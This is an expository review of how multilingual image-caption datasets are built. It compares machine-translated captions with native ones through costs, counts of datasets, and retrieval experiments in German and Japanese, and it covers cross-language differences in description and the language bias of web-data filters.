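Makers of image-text datasets translate English captions mainly to save money. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal et al., 2022) reports that captions written in English average 49.5 characters, so a million captions contain about 50 million characters. Papers on caption sets rarely give unit prices, so the table below assumes round figures: a commercial translation service charges $20 per million characters, and a speaker earns $10 an hour and needs one minute to write or translate a caption, or 15 seconds to check one.

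| Route | Work for one million captions in one language | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translation service | 50 million characters | $1,000 |
| Translation service, with a speaker checking every caption | 50 million characters and 4,200 hours | $43,000 |
| Human translation | 16,700 hours | $167,000 |
| New captions by speakers | 16,700 hours | $167,000 |

At that wage, a speaker would have to write each caption in under half a second to match the price of the translation service, so the service would still be cheaper after any realistic change in the rates. On these assumptions, human translation saves no money compared with writing new captions, so a builder who pays speakers for every caption might as well ask them to describe the picture themselves.

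Open translation models, which builders can run on their own or rented computers, may be cheaper still. Visheratin budgeted $1,000 for an entire project that produced 21 million translated captions. If that budget covered the translation, each million captions cost at most $47 to translate.

Translation is also much faster. The 16,700 hours in the table are about eight years of full-time work for one person, and the builder first has to find and train people to do it. A builder covering a hundred languages has to repeat this for each one.

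Translation also lets builders reuse labels that would be expensive to produce again. Visual Genome, for example, is an English dataset with detailed image annotations. *Multilingual Multimodality* (Chandu and Geramifard, 2022) describes how researchers machine-translated part of it into Hindi and had people correct the Hindi while looking at the images. Builders can also reuse the answers in datasets of questions about images, because a correct answer usually remains correct in translation.

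Some training methods need the same content in several languages. In *UC2*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave their model an image with an English caption and its translation, and hid words with the same meaning in both. They hid both words so that the model had to use the picture to work out "dog", rather than find the answer in, say, the German caption. Captions written independently may have few matching words, so this method works much better with translations. Identical content also keeps scores comparable across languages, as in XNLI.

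Translation can also give every language as many different captions as English has, so small languages' captions don't have to be repeated many times, as they are in rebalancing. Visheratin thinks the model does well in low-resource languages mainly because every language has an equal share of the captions.

### How many caption sets are translated

*Image captioning in different languages* (van Miltenburg, 2024) lists caption sets in languages other than English. Of its 68 entries, which cover 23 languages, it marks 38 as only translated, 25 as only independently collected, and 5 as both. Translated sets are the majority, but a smaller one than the literature on multilingual models might suggest.

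The source of the pictures makes a large difference:

| Source of the pictures | Translated only | Independent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English caption set, such as COCO or Flickr30K | 37 | 7 | 5 |
| Another collection | 1 | 18 | 0 |

Researchers usually translate the captions when their pictures already have English ones. When they use new pictures, such as Thai dishes or Bengali street scenes, they almost always have people write the captions. In nine of the 23 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, every entry has only translated captions.

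These counts are approximate. The list grew out of eight years of search alerts for "MS COCO" and "Flickr30K", so it probably over-represents sets derived from those two. A set of a few thousand captions also counts the same as STAIR, which has 820,000 Japanese captions for COCO images. It can also be unclear whether a set was translated or newly written. Chandu and Geramifard class STAIR as machine-translated, while both van Miltenburg and Zhou and colleagues describe its captions as newly collected. Annotators who correct machine translations sometimes replace them altogether, so a translated set can include newly written captions.

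Adding the 36 languages of Crossmodal-3600 brings the published total to 42. That total includes Brazilian Portuguese and Portuguese as additions to Crossmodal-3600, which already covers Portuguese, so 40 is more accurate. Either total is a small fraction of the roughly 500 languages that van Miltenburg, following the linguist Steven Bird, calls institutional.

Translated captions dominate the curated datasets that researchers build and share, but they are a small part of all the image-text pairs used for training. The largest collections come from the web, where people mostly write captions in the language of the page. According to Manea and Libovický, ALIGN was trained on 1.8 billion pairs in more than 100 languages, and mSigLIP on 30 billion pairs in 109 languages. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues translated 3.3 million captions into five languages, for a total of 16.5 million.

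### From translated captions to rewritten ones

In *Globetrotter*, Surís, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) combined COCO, Flickr30K and Conceptual Captions into a set of 4.1 million image-caption pairs in 52 languages. They wanted a system that learns to translate through pictures, matching a Hindi sentence with a French one because their photographs looked alike. Each training image had a caption in only one language, because captions in two languages would have given the system a ready-made translation.

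A year later, Zhou and colleagues gave every image in Conceptual Captions captions in six languages. They added German, French, Czech, Japanese and Chinese to English because their planned tests required them. None of these was a low-resource language, but they expected that better translation systems would allow them to add some.

Visheratin covered many low-resource languages, but started from English captions that a model had written. Another program then translated them into languages such as Amharic, so no person described the pictures in any language.

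Builders of chatbots that discuss images then began to translate instructions, which are example conversations about a picture. For *PALO*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) first tried GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Its translations had errors in punctuation and grammatical gender, and left some English words untranslated. Native speakers corrected 1,000 conversations in each language, and the researchers trained the model further on the corrections. The improved model then translated about 150,000 instructions into nine languages.

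Scores improved greatly where the original model was weakest. In Bengali, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7, compared with 13.9 for a similar model trained only on English instructions. In English, it lost 3.7 points. Training on the Bengali translations alone gave a Bengali score of 34.8, so the instructions in other languages helped too. The test used only 24 images, and its questions were translated from English and corrected by human reviewers. It therefore shows that the model learned to answer in Bengali, but it is a poor measure of how well the model understands pictures from Bangladesh.

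Maya, another model from 2024, combined a machine-translated version of the same kind of data with PALO's corpus. The makers of Pangea took pictures from a multilingual web collection to make their data more varied. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to help prepare English instructions, translate them and adapt them to local contexts. Viveiros and colleagues reused some of this material in TowerVision, along with questions that other researchers had generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Such data can teach a model the names of local dishes or festivals, but the wording is still machine-generated.

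In the newest of these projects, a model rewrites captions instead of translating them. For *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) started from PixMo, a dataset of pictures that people had described aloud in English. They gave the model Qwen3-VL each picture with a transcript of its description, and had it write a caption in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish. Their motivation was partly legal, since many datasets contain text from commercial models whose terms restrict reuse.

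The model was allowed to use the picture to check the transcript, but not to add anything to it. If the English speaker had said only "a black jug", the model could not have called it a jebena, even if it recognised one. This rule reduces the risk of invented details and still lets the model resolve ambiguous words such as "rock". Reviewers found the language correct in at least 95% of the captions they read in each language. The content was correct in 96% of the Italian captions but only 79% of the French ones, partly because of errors in the transcripts.

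The table summarises these projects. The numbers of languages include English.

| Project | Material translated | Translator | Languages | Other non-English material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globetrotter (2020) | Captions from three English sets | Amazon Translate | 52 | None |
| UC2 (2021) | 3.3 million web captions | Microsoft Azure | 6 | None |
| NLLB-CLIP (2023) | 106,246 machine-written captions | NLLB-3.3B, an open model | 201 | None |
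| PALO (2024) | About 150,000 instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained on corrections | 10 | None |
| Maya (2024) | Captions and instructions | Machine translation | 8, or 10 with PALO's data | None reported |
| Pangea (2024) | English instructions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | Machine-adapted cultural material |
| TowerVision (2025) | PixMo captions | Tower, a translation model | 20, including dialects | Machine-written cultural questions |
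| Multi-PixMo (2026) | Questions, with captions and answers rewritten | Qwen3-VL | 5 | Machine-written questions about charts and tables |

Some builders combine translated data with native-language data. Dima and colleagues compare seven models for languages other than English, all of which used machine translation at some stage. One of them, the Italian model LLaVA-NDiNO, was also trained on image-text data originally in Italian. This would be harder to do in Amharic, which has less of this material on the web, while Italian has plenty.

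### Crossmodal-3600

Having people write captions in each language, instead of translating English ones, takes a lot of time. For Crossmodal-3600, Google had people write 261,375 captions in 36 languages for 3,600 photographs. The dataset is meant for testing captioning models, so it is small compared with training datasets. Even so, at one minute per caption, the writing alone would take about 4,400 hours.

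Thapliyal and colleagues first looked for 100 photographs for each language, taken where people speak it, using the location data stored in the image files. They started with the languages that had the fewest candidates, and widened the search to the country or continent when they ran short. This worked for most languages, but for Hindi they took all 100 photographs from anywhere in the world, because they had already assigned the suitable Indian ones to Bengali and Telugu.

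The annotators were native speakers where possible and otherwise fluent, and all could read English. Each worked on 15 pictures at a time. They first rated English captions that a captioning model had written for the pictures, which taught them the desired style without long instructions. Then, with the English captions hidden, they described each picture in their own language. With 15 pictures in a batch, they were unlikely to remember the exact English wording. In most languages, two people worked on every picture independently.

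One photograph has the English caption "A vintage sports car in a showroom with many other vintage sports cars". A Spanish annotator mentioned that the car was silver and had the number 42, and a Thai annotator wrote about multicoloured convertibles. A translation of the English caption would have left out these details.

The method did not entirely remove the influence of English. Thapliyal and Pont-Tuset (2022), in a blog post also called *Crossmodal-3600*, explain that the English captions followed a fixed pattern of main objects, activity and surroundings. Annotators who adopted this pattern would describe a woman pouring coffee in a room, and might leave out that it was the first of three rounds. The researchers deliberately chose this pattern because they wanted captions to describe what is visible, in a consistent style across languages. Annotators also had to read English, which excluded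 many speakers, and in low-resource languages they were usually linguists with advanced knowledge of the language.

Getting good captions also took trial runs, four or five for each of the first six languages and one or two for each later one. Annotators then rated 600 captions per language. They considered more than 90% good or excellent in most languages, but only 70% in Swahili.

For training, the same researchers used Google's translation service to translate the captions in COCO and Conceptual Captions into 34 languages, then trained their own captioning models on the result. They had to leave out Cusco Quechua, a language of Peru, because the service did not support it, even though people could write captions in it. Machine translation may therefore be unavailable for the languages with the least data.

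Crossmodal-3600 also provides good evidence that translated training data can be useful, because its own captions are not translations. Visheratin used it to compare the larger version of NLLB-CLIP with mSigLIP, which was trained on far more web data. In Bengali, the first result was the right match 40% of the time for NLLB-CLIP and 6% for mSigLIP. mSigLIP did better in English, by 46% to 36%, and in Spanish. Translation seems to help most in languages with few captions on the web. However, the text part of NLLB-CLIP came from a translation system already trained on Bengali, so the experiment does not show how much the translated captions contributed.

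### Languages with text, with images and with tests

Developers often advertise how many languages a model supports, but that number can mean several things. Manea and Libovický separately count the languages in which a model's text part was trained, the languages with image-text training data, and the languages in which its makers reported test results. The table shows six of the models they reviewed.

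| Model | Text training | Image-text training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC2 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| ALIGN | 104 | more than 100 | 4 |
| mSigLIP | 101 | 109 | 36 |
| mBLIP | 101 | 96 | 39 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Maya | 23 | 8 | 8 |

UC2 learned 94 languages from text alone, so in those languages it relies on cross-lingual transfer to connect words with pictures. Its makers did not report how well this worked, but Manea and Libovický give its average accuracy on MaRVL as 57.3%. MaRVL is a true-or-false test, so guessing would score about 50%, and UC2 had learned four of the test's five languages (Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish) only from text. Translation can nominally close the gap between the languages a model has seen in text and those it has seen with images. mBLIP's makers translated its training data into 95 languages, which is why its first two figures are so close.

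The web-trained models have a different gap, between the roughly one hundred languages in their image-text pairs and the far fewer with reported results. Results for mSigLIP cover 36 languages, the same number as the Crossmodal-3600 test, so the available test largely determines which languages developers check. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot compare training languages with tested ones, because the developers give few details about which languages are in their training data.

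NLLB-CLIP has the same number in every column only because Visheratin also used translation to make the tests. For the full set of 200 languages, NLLB-3.3B translated both the training captions and the test captions. If NLLB-3.3B always uses the wrong word for "jug" in some language, NLLB-CLIP learns that wrong word, which also counts as correct in the test.

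## What a caption loses in translation

A better translation system can correct a wrong word for "jug", but even a perfect translation keeps the English speaker's choices of what to mention and how specifically to describe it. A translated dataset also keeps the original pictures. A collection of photographs taken mostly in North America may not contain a single jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, and rewriting its captions won't show a model what one looks like.

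Each of these losses has a different remedy. Better software reduces translation errors. Captions written by speakers of the language, or good imitations of them, replace the English speaker's choices. Only new photographs can make up for a poor choice of pictures. Researchers have measured the effects of translation errors and English speakers' choices in a few languages, but know much less about the effect of the pictures.

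### A retrieval experiment in German

German has plenty of data, including a set of captions that few other languages can match. Multi30K, a German companion to Flickr30K, has five captions for each photograph, written by native speakers looking at the picture. It also has a professional translation of one of the photograph's five English captions, made by translators who saw only the text. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training* (Buettner and Kovashka, 2024) used these captions to compare translated with native training data.

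They started from mCLIP, a CLIP-type model whose text part is XLM-R, and trained it further on 9,666 photographs. They repeated this with different captions for the photographs, and tested each version on other photographs with native German captions. Given a photograph, the model had to find its caption, and given a caption, it had to find the photograph. Recall at k is the percentage of searches in which the right match is among the first k results. Mean recall averages six of these figures:

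mean recall = (I₁ + I₅ + I₁₀ + T₁ + T₅ + T₁₀) / 6

where I₁, I₅ and I₁₀ are recall at 1, 5 and 10 when the model searches for a caption, and T₁, T₅ and T₁₀ are the same when it searches for a photograph. For example, a model that puts the right match first in 20% of searches, in the top five in 42% and in the top ten in 52%, in both directions, has a mean recall of 38.

| Captions used for further training | Mean recall |
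|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| Machine translation into German | 33.4 |
| Machine translation, plus translated paraphrases | 34.7 |
| Professional translation into German | 36.8 |
| Native German | 38.4 |

Captions written by Germans beat machine-translated captions by 5.0 points. Professional translations beat the machine's by 3.4 points, and because both started from the same English captions, that gap reflects translation quality. The Germans' own captions beat the professional translations by the other 1.6 points. By this measure, about two-thirds of the loss came from translation quality.

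Two German speakers also rated 50 professional translations and 50 machine translations without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 3, the professional translations averaged 2.73 and the machine translations 2.16. But part of the 3.4 points came from the set-up, because Buettner and Kovashka limited each machine translation to 40 tokens. A later study by the same group found that a limit of 200 produced much better translations.

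Buettner and Kovashka attribute the 1.6 points to differences in perception between English and German speakers. The experiment cannot establish this, because the same 185 people wrote the native training captions and the test captions. A model trained on their captions learns their usual length and phrasing, which helps on the test whether or not other Germans write that way. The English captions also mention objects about 50% more often than the German ones, so a model trained on translations learns from more detailed captions than those in the test. Testing on captions by other Germans, such as those in Crossmodal-3600, could show how much of the advantage remains, but Buettner and Kovashka did not do this.

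"Perception" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports, because German speakers can leave a man's trousers out of a description even though they saw them. The experiment measures how people describe pictures, which is what matters to someone building a search engine. The 1.6 points are best read as an upper limit on how much German speakers' choices contributed in this test.

### Rewriting captions before translation

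Buettner and Kovashka also tried to make the English captions more varied before translating them. Replacing the names of objects with broader terms, such as "animal" for "dog", added 0.3 points. Having the language model Llama 3 paraphrase the captions freely added 0.7 points, as did having it imitate a sample of German captions. Combining the two kinds of paraphrase added 1.3 points, about a quarter of the gap.

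Some paraphrases helped by using more specific words, such as "skier" for "man on skis". Others lost information, as when Llama 3 reduced a flamboyant young woman in a red bikini and a red feathered headdress to "a bikini-clad woman". Because Llama 3 worked from the text alone, it also could not add details that the English speaker had not mentioned.

Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, therefore used a version of Llama that could see the picture. They worked on German again and on Japanese, for which they used COCO photographs and the native captions in STAIR. For each language, they set aside 9,666 photographs with both English and native captions as a reference set. The procedure for a Japanese training caption was as follows:

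1. A program finds the reference photograph most similar to the training photograph.
2. Llama receives the training photograph with its English caption, and the reference photograph's English and Japanese captions, with the Japanese one translated into English.
3. Llama changes the training caption in the way that the Japanese caption differs from the English one.
4. A translation system turns the new caption into Japanese.

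In one example, the English reference caption was "A person is riding a snowboard down a hill in the snow", while the Japanese speaker's caption described a person in blue clothing snowboarding on the snow. For a training photograph of someone skiing down a steep hill, Llama produced "A person wearing a red hat is skiing on the snow". It mentioned clothing because the Japanese caption had, but used the hat from the new photograph.

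Each time the program used a photograph in training, it randomly selected either the original or the rewritten caption. For comparison, the researchers also tested text-only paraphrases and free rewrites, for which they gave Llama the picture but no reference captions.

| Captions used for further training | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Machine translation and paraphrases | 40.2 | 37.6 |
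| Machine translation and free rewrites | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| Machine translation and guided rewrites | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Machine translation and all three | 42.0 | – |
| Native | 44.7 | 38.8 |

In the new study, the gap between machine-translated and native German captions fell from 5.0 points to 1.4. This study used the longer translation limit and much larger training batches, so much of the original gap probably came from the first study's settings. In Japanese, the gap was 6.2 points. Japanese speakers may differ more from English speakers in how they describe pictures than German speakers do, or the Japanese translations may have been worse. The experiment had no professional translations for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

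Guided rewriting recovered 2.7 of the 6.2 points in Japanese, and all three methods together recovered 3.5. Free rewriting alone recovered 1.9 points without using any Japanese captions, so most of the benefit came from more varied descriptions of each picture. Free rewriting may therefore help languages with no native captions, provided a translation system supports them.

In German, guided rewriting matched native captions, but the model trained on its output had twice as many captions to learn from. The method also used 9,666 native captions as references, as many as the native-trained model used for training. A builder who had those captions could train on them directly. The Japanese experiment is closer to a useful case, because the same number of references guided the rewriting of captions for 73,117 photographs. At one minute per caption, a speaker could write 9,666 references in about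 160 hours.

Buettner and colleagues also looked at the searches in which the native-trained Japanese model had the right match in its top ten and the translation-trained model did not. The native-trained model had a mean recall of 58.9 on these searches, compared with only 15.1 for guided rewriting and 11.4 for plain paraphrasing. Part of the last two scores is probably due to chance, since any newly trained model would find a few matches that an earlier one had missed.

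The references also seem to help mainly in their own language. When the researchers tested the Japanese-trained models on Crossmodal-3600, guided rewrites worked best in Japanese, but free rewrites worked better in Chinese and in Czech, where they scored 45.6 compared with 44.2 for guided ones. A builder working on ten languages would therefore need ten sets of reference captions.

A language such as Amharic poses a further problem because its reference captions pass through English. If the translation system renders "jebena" as "pot", Llama never receives the Amharic word and will write "pot" too.

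### How descriptions differ between languages

Two people who speak the same language also describe a picture differently, so native captions are only worth imitating if speakers of one language share habits that speakers of another lack.

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared what the Crossmodal-3600 captions mention in seven languages that all have plenty of data. They translated the captions into English with GPT-4, then used a program to list the objects in each caption, their attributes (such as colour) and the relations between them. Captions in one language named an average of 2.98 different objects per picture, while captions from three languages together named 4.35, or 46.0% more. The combined captions also contained 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes.

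These figures probably overstate the difference between languages. Crossmodal-3600 guarantees only two captions per picture in each language, so the researchers may often have compared three captions with two. A third caption usually adds objects, whatever its language. When they compared sets of three captions written by AI models, the mixed sets named 21.9% more objects.

*Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a test in which ten English speakers and ten Japanese speakers described 30 pictures. Ten English captions named 9.13 objects on average and ten Japanese captions named 8.97. A mix of five English and five Japanese captions named 9.90, about 9% more than the single-language sets, though with ten captions there are fewer objects left to add.

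The earlier version also reports a check on the translations, in which a classifier predicted the original language of each translated caption. It was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among the seven languages. Ye and colleagues conclude that the translations carried few traces of the original languages. But the result also suggests that differences in what speakers mention are hard to see in a single caption and only emerge over many.

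*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2025) compares captions in 31 languages from Crossmodal-3600. Berger and Ponti translated the captions into English, matched the nouns to 25 broad categories, and checked by hand which categories were visible in each picture. This let them calculate how often speakers of each language mentioned a category when it was visible.

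Across all the languages, speakers mentioned animals, food and people in about two-thirds of the captions where they could have, and jewellery in only 7%. The languages differed most in how often speakers mentioned the sky, plants and mountains. Neighbouring and related languages were somewhat more alike, but the correlations were weak (0.34 for distance and 0.26 for language family).

Berger and Ponti left out Bengali, Māori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu because Google's translations from them were too poor, so their study lacks some of the languages for which the question matters most. They also point out that Crossmodal-3600 had only two annotators per language, so what looks like a national habit may be the habit of two people.

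They therefore compared English and Japanese again using COCO and STAIR, which are much larger than Crossmodal-3600. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. English speakers mentioned furniture 1.4 times as often as Japanese speakers, and Japanese speakers mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often as English speakers. In Crossmodal-3600, the ratio for clothing was 3.8. The larger datasets confirm the direction of the difference but suggest a smaller effect, although the pictures were different too.

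Buettner and Kovashka's counts for German also show differences in both directions. English captions mentioned trousers 143% more often, shirts 112% more often and jackets 43% more often. English captions named more objects overall, so only the figures for trousers and shirts stand out. German captions still mentioned tables 37% more often. They also tended to describe people more specifically, using "workers" or "athletes" where English speakers wrote "people". In one picture, an English speaker saw a table where a German speaker saw a *Heurigen* bench, the kind found in Austrian wine taverns.

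Researchers often explain such differences with older psychological experiments. In 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants, and the Japanese said more about the surroundings and the relationships between things. Berger and Ponti describe studies of culture and perception as mostly narrow and hard to replicate, but they cite a later study that found the same effect with Japanese and Canadian participants.

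Their results only partly fit the theory. Background features such as the sky varied most between languages, and Japanese speakers mentioned mountains more often than English speakers. But English speakers more often mentioned buildings, furniture and bodies of water, which are also often in the background. Dataset builders can count what speakers mention without settling whether the theory is right. They should be more cautious about instructing a model to "describe the background as a Japanese person would".

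### Words for local things

Specific local words are easier to study than general habits of description. *CaMMT* (Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built around culture-specific items, which are words or concepts that have no direct equivalent in another culture or have different associations there. The test covers 19 languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Igbo, and contains 5,817 triples, each with an image, an English caption and a caption in a regional language. The researchers used a language model to turn existing questions and answers about local pictures into captions, and a native speaker from each region corrected them.

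For 1,550 captions with culture-specific items, the speaker wrote two English versions. One keeps the local word, as in "The name for this type of Mexican informal market is tianguis". The other replaces "tianguis" with "flea market".

Suppose a dataset builder translates two captions into Spanish, one using "tianguis" and the other "flea market". The translation system only has to copy "tianguis". A literal translation of "flea market" gives *mercado de pulgas*, which is good Spanish but loses the Mexican name. To restore it, the system has to infer from the rest of the caption or the photograph which word a Mexican would use.

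Villa-Cueva and colleagues had three models translate both kinds of sentence, with and without the picture, and counted how often the local word appeared in the translations.

| Model | Word replaced in English: text only | Word replaced in English: with image | Word kept in English: text only | Word kept in English: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 20.3% | 23.1% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
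| Gemma 3 27B | 32.5% | 36.0% | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 44.1% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The models usually kept the local word when the English sentence included it. When it did not, they restored the word less than half the time, and giving them the picture added only 2 to 4 percentage points. The differences between models were much larger, which suggests that whether a model has learned the local word matters more than whether it is given the picture. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may restore more. But the test sentences contain unusually strong hints, such as "Mexican informal market", and an ordinary caption such as "People shopping at a flea market" would give a model weaker hints.

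Pictures help more with ambiguous words such as "rock". On an older test of such words, adding the picture raised Gemini's score for translation into French from 43.1 to 55.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A picture can show which meaning the writer intended, but it does not supply the word for what it shows, such as "tianguis" for a market.

Native speakers still noticed an improvement when they compared translations made with and without pictures. In 126 comparisons across three models, 21 regions and both directions of translation, they preferred the version made with the picture more often in 85 and the text-only version more often in 37. Their reasons included local words, ambiguity and grammatical gender. For example, a picture can show whether an "athlete" is a man or a woman, which Arabic has to express.

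A simpler solution is to keep the local word in the English caption from the start. When English had no equivalent, speakers chose to keep the word in 94% of cases for languages in the Latin script and 75% for languages in other scripts. There was only one annotator per region, so these figures reflect the preferences of about two dozen people. The caption writer must also know the word, and the visitor to Addis Ababa did not.

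### Pictures chosen for English speakers

People who write captions in their own language may still be describing pictures chosen for an English dataset. *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (Berger, Frermann and colleagues, 2023) examines nine sets of native captions in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. Five of the six non-English sets reused photographs from English datasets. The sports photographs mainly show basketball and baseball, which are popular in the United States.

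One photograph shows two basketball players. An English caption gives their shirt numbers and describes one jumping with the ball while the other guards him. The German and Chinese captions describe only two men playing basketball. These captions are native data, but they contain little that a translation of the English one would lack. Berger and colleagues suggest that annotators give more detail about familiar sports, but note that different instructions could also explain such differences.

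People do not generally seem to write more detailed captions for pictures from their own region. Berger and Ponti found that speakers of most languages in Crossmodal-3600 mentioned about as many things in those pictures as in pictures from elsewhere. The main exceptions were Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai speakers, who mentioned more in pictures from home. But these counts do not measure how specific the words are. "Pot" and "jebena" each count as one object, and a native speaker will write "jebena" only if there is one in the picture.

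The picture strongly affects what people write in a caption, whatever their language. Speakers of all 31 languages mentioned more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in those from English-speaking areas. Berger and colleagues found that captions in English, Chinese and Japanese were all most likely to contain a number when the picture had four labelled objects. A builder who changes the captions but keeps the same pictures therefore leaves much of the captions' content unchanged.

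The retrieval experiments in German and Japanese cannot measure this loss. Both the native-trained and the translation-trained models learned from photographs in Flickr30K or COCO, and the main tests used other photographs from the same collections. The gaps of 1.4 to 6.2 points therefore exclude any gain from training on pictures of other places.

Choosing pictures by location helps variety but does not guarantee it. In Crossmodal-3600, whose pictures were chosen this way, Berger and Ponti found that 17 of the 100 Ukrainian photographs show the same protest.

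## Gathering captions written in each language from the web

Web pages in a language can supply pictures its speakers chose and the words they chose to describe them, which translated English captions lack. An Amharic recipe page, for example, may show a jebena and name it in the alt text. To build a dataset this way, developers collect images with alt text in every language, discard pairs whose text does not match the image, and balance the rest so that common subjects do not crowd out rare ones. Discarding pairs is the risky step because the usual filters also remove good captions in most languages.

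### LAION-5B and WebLI

The largest public collection is LAION-5B, which the non-profit group LAION assembled from Common Crawl. Nezhurina, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION TRANSLATED*, count 2.27 billion image-caption pairs in identified languages other than English and 1.26 billion with no identified language. They translated all of these captions into English on 160 graphics processors. At the speed they report, 34 captions per processor per second, the job takes about seven and a half days.

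LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Both versions contain web addresses rather than images, so fewer images can be retrieved as websites change. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) reused a counting test that relied on LAION pictures and found that several were gone by July 2025.

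Google's WebLI is larger, with 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages, according to *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). Google researchers built a version with 100 billion image-text pairs for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025). Google has not released either version, so outside researchers can use the findings but have to collect their own data.

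### How a filter discards good captions

Much alt text has little to do with its picture. Builders therefore usually have an existing CLIP-type model score how similar each image is to its text, and keep the pairs above a threshold. If that model learned mostly from English, it gives low scores to captions it cannot read. The scores in this table are invented to show the effect on the photograph of the coffee ceremony:

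| Alt text | Fits the picture | Score | Kept at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: "A woman pouring coffee from a clay pot" | Yes | 0.34 | Yes |
| English: "Coffee beans, free delivery" | Barely | 0.29 | Yes |
| Amharic: "Almaz pours the abol from the jebena" | Yes | 0.22 | No |
| Amharic: "Click here for the weather" | No | 0.20 | No |

The filter keeps an advertisement and discards the most informative caption. A threshold of 0.21 for all languages would keep that caption but also let in many bad English ones. A separate threshold for Amharic works in this example, but only because the model still ranks the two Amharic texts correctly. In a language the model was barely trained on, the ranking may be close to random.

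Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, studied 128 million image-caption pairs sampled from Common Crawl. They estimate that English makes up about a third of such a crawl but most of the data in popular training sets. They cite LAION-5B as an example, which is doubtful because over 3.5 billion of its almost 6 billion pairs have captions in another language or an unidentified one. Their own filtering is clearer evidence of a bias toward English. When they kept the best-scoring fifth of the pairs, 58% of those had English captions. Their counts imply that the filter kept about 37% of the English pairs and 12% of the others.

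Non-English alt text might describe images less well, so the researchers translated every caption into English and filtered again. The filter then kept about 28% of the English pairs and 17% of the non-English pairs. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the language of the captions rather than how well they fitted the images. These figures are approximate because the language detector made mistakes, such as labelling "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese.

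Filters can also discard pictures from outside the West that have English captions. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 5 billion English image-caption pairs selected with OpenAI's CLIP and another on 5 billion chosen at random. The model trained on the selected pairs did better on the usual Western tests but worse on tests with pictures from around the world.

One remedy is to score captions with a model trained on many languages, as LAION did for its non-English captions. This helps only in languages the model has learned reasonably well.

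### What non-English pairs add to an English model

Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP-type models on their filtered sets. They tested the models on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from North America and Western Europe, and on GeoDE, which has photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. The GeoDE column gives each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst.

| Training captions | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
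|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered in the original languages | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same pairs, then translated | 25.6 | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Translated, then filtered | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| First and third sets together | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating the captions of image-caption pairs that had already passed the filter lowered the scores. The gain came from pairs the filter had previously rejected, so non-English pairs have value apart from the language of their captions, even for a model used only in English. With ten times as much training, the combined set's lead over the first set on ImageNet grew from 2.0 points to 3.3.

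It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the new pictures rather than their captions. When the researchers replaced the translated captions with ones written by a captioning model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, but scores for matching images with texts rose. The captioning model had seen little non-English material and may have described unfamiliar pictures badly.

Low-resource languages contributed little to these gains. Russian and Japanese were not among the twenty most common languages after the first filtering, but were among the top eight once the captions had been translated into English. African languages made up only a small fraction of the data, but accuracy on African pictures rose by 5.5 points in one comparison, more than for any other region. The resulting models accept only English text, so they don't directly help someone who searches in Amharic.

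Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (*No Filter*, 2024) ran a similar comparison with far more data. They trained models on 10 billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, using only English captions, captions in all languages, or captions in all languages translated into English.

| Test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
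| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects worldwide | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Country of a photograph, from 25 examples each | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. The test of guessing a photo's country uses only the part of the model that processes images, and on that test, training on the original captions worked as well as training on the translated ones. Translation helped on the other tests partly because their labels are in English.

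Adding other languages lowered ImageNet accuracy here but raised it for Nguyen and colleagues, probably because the two studies had different amounts of English data. Nguyen's team had only about 40 million English pairs, and their best English-only model used 16 million of them. WebLI has billions, so each pair in another language replaced a usable English one.

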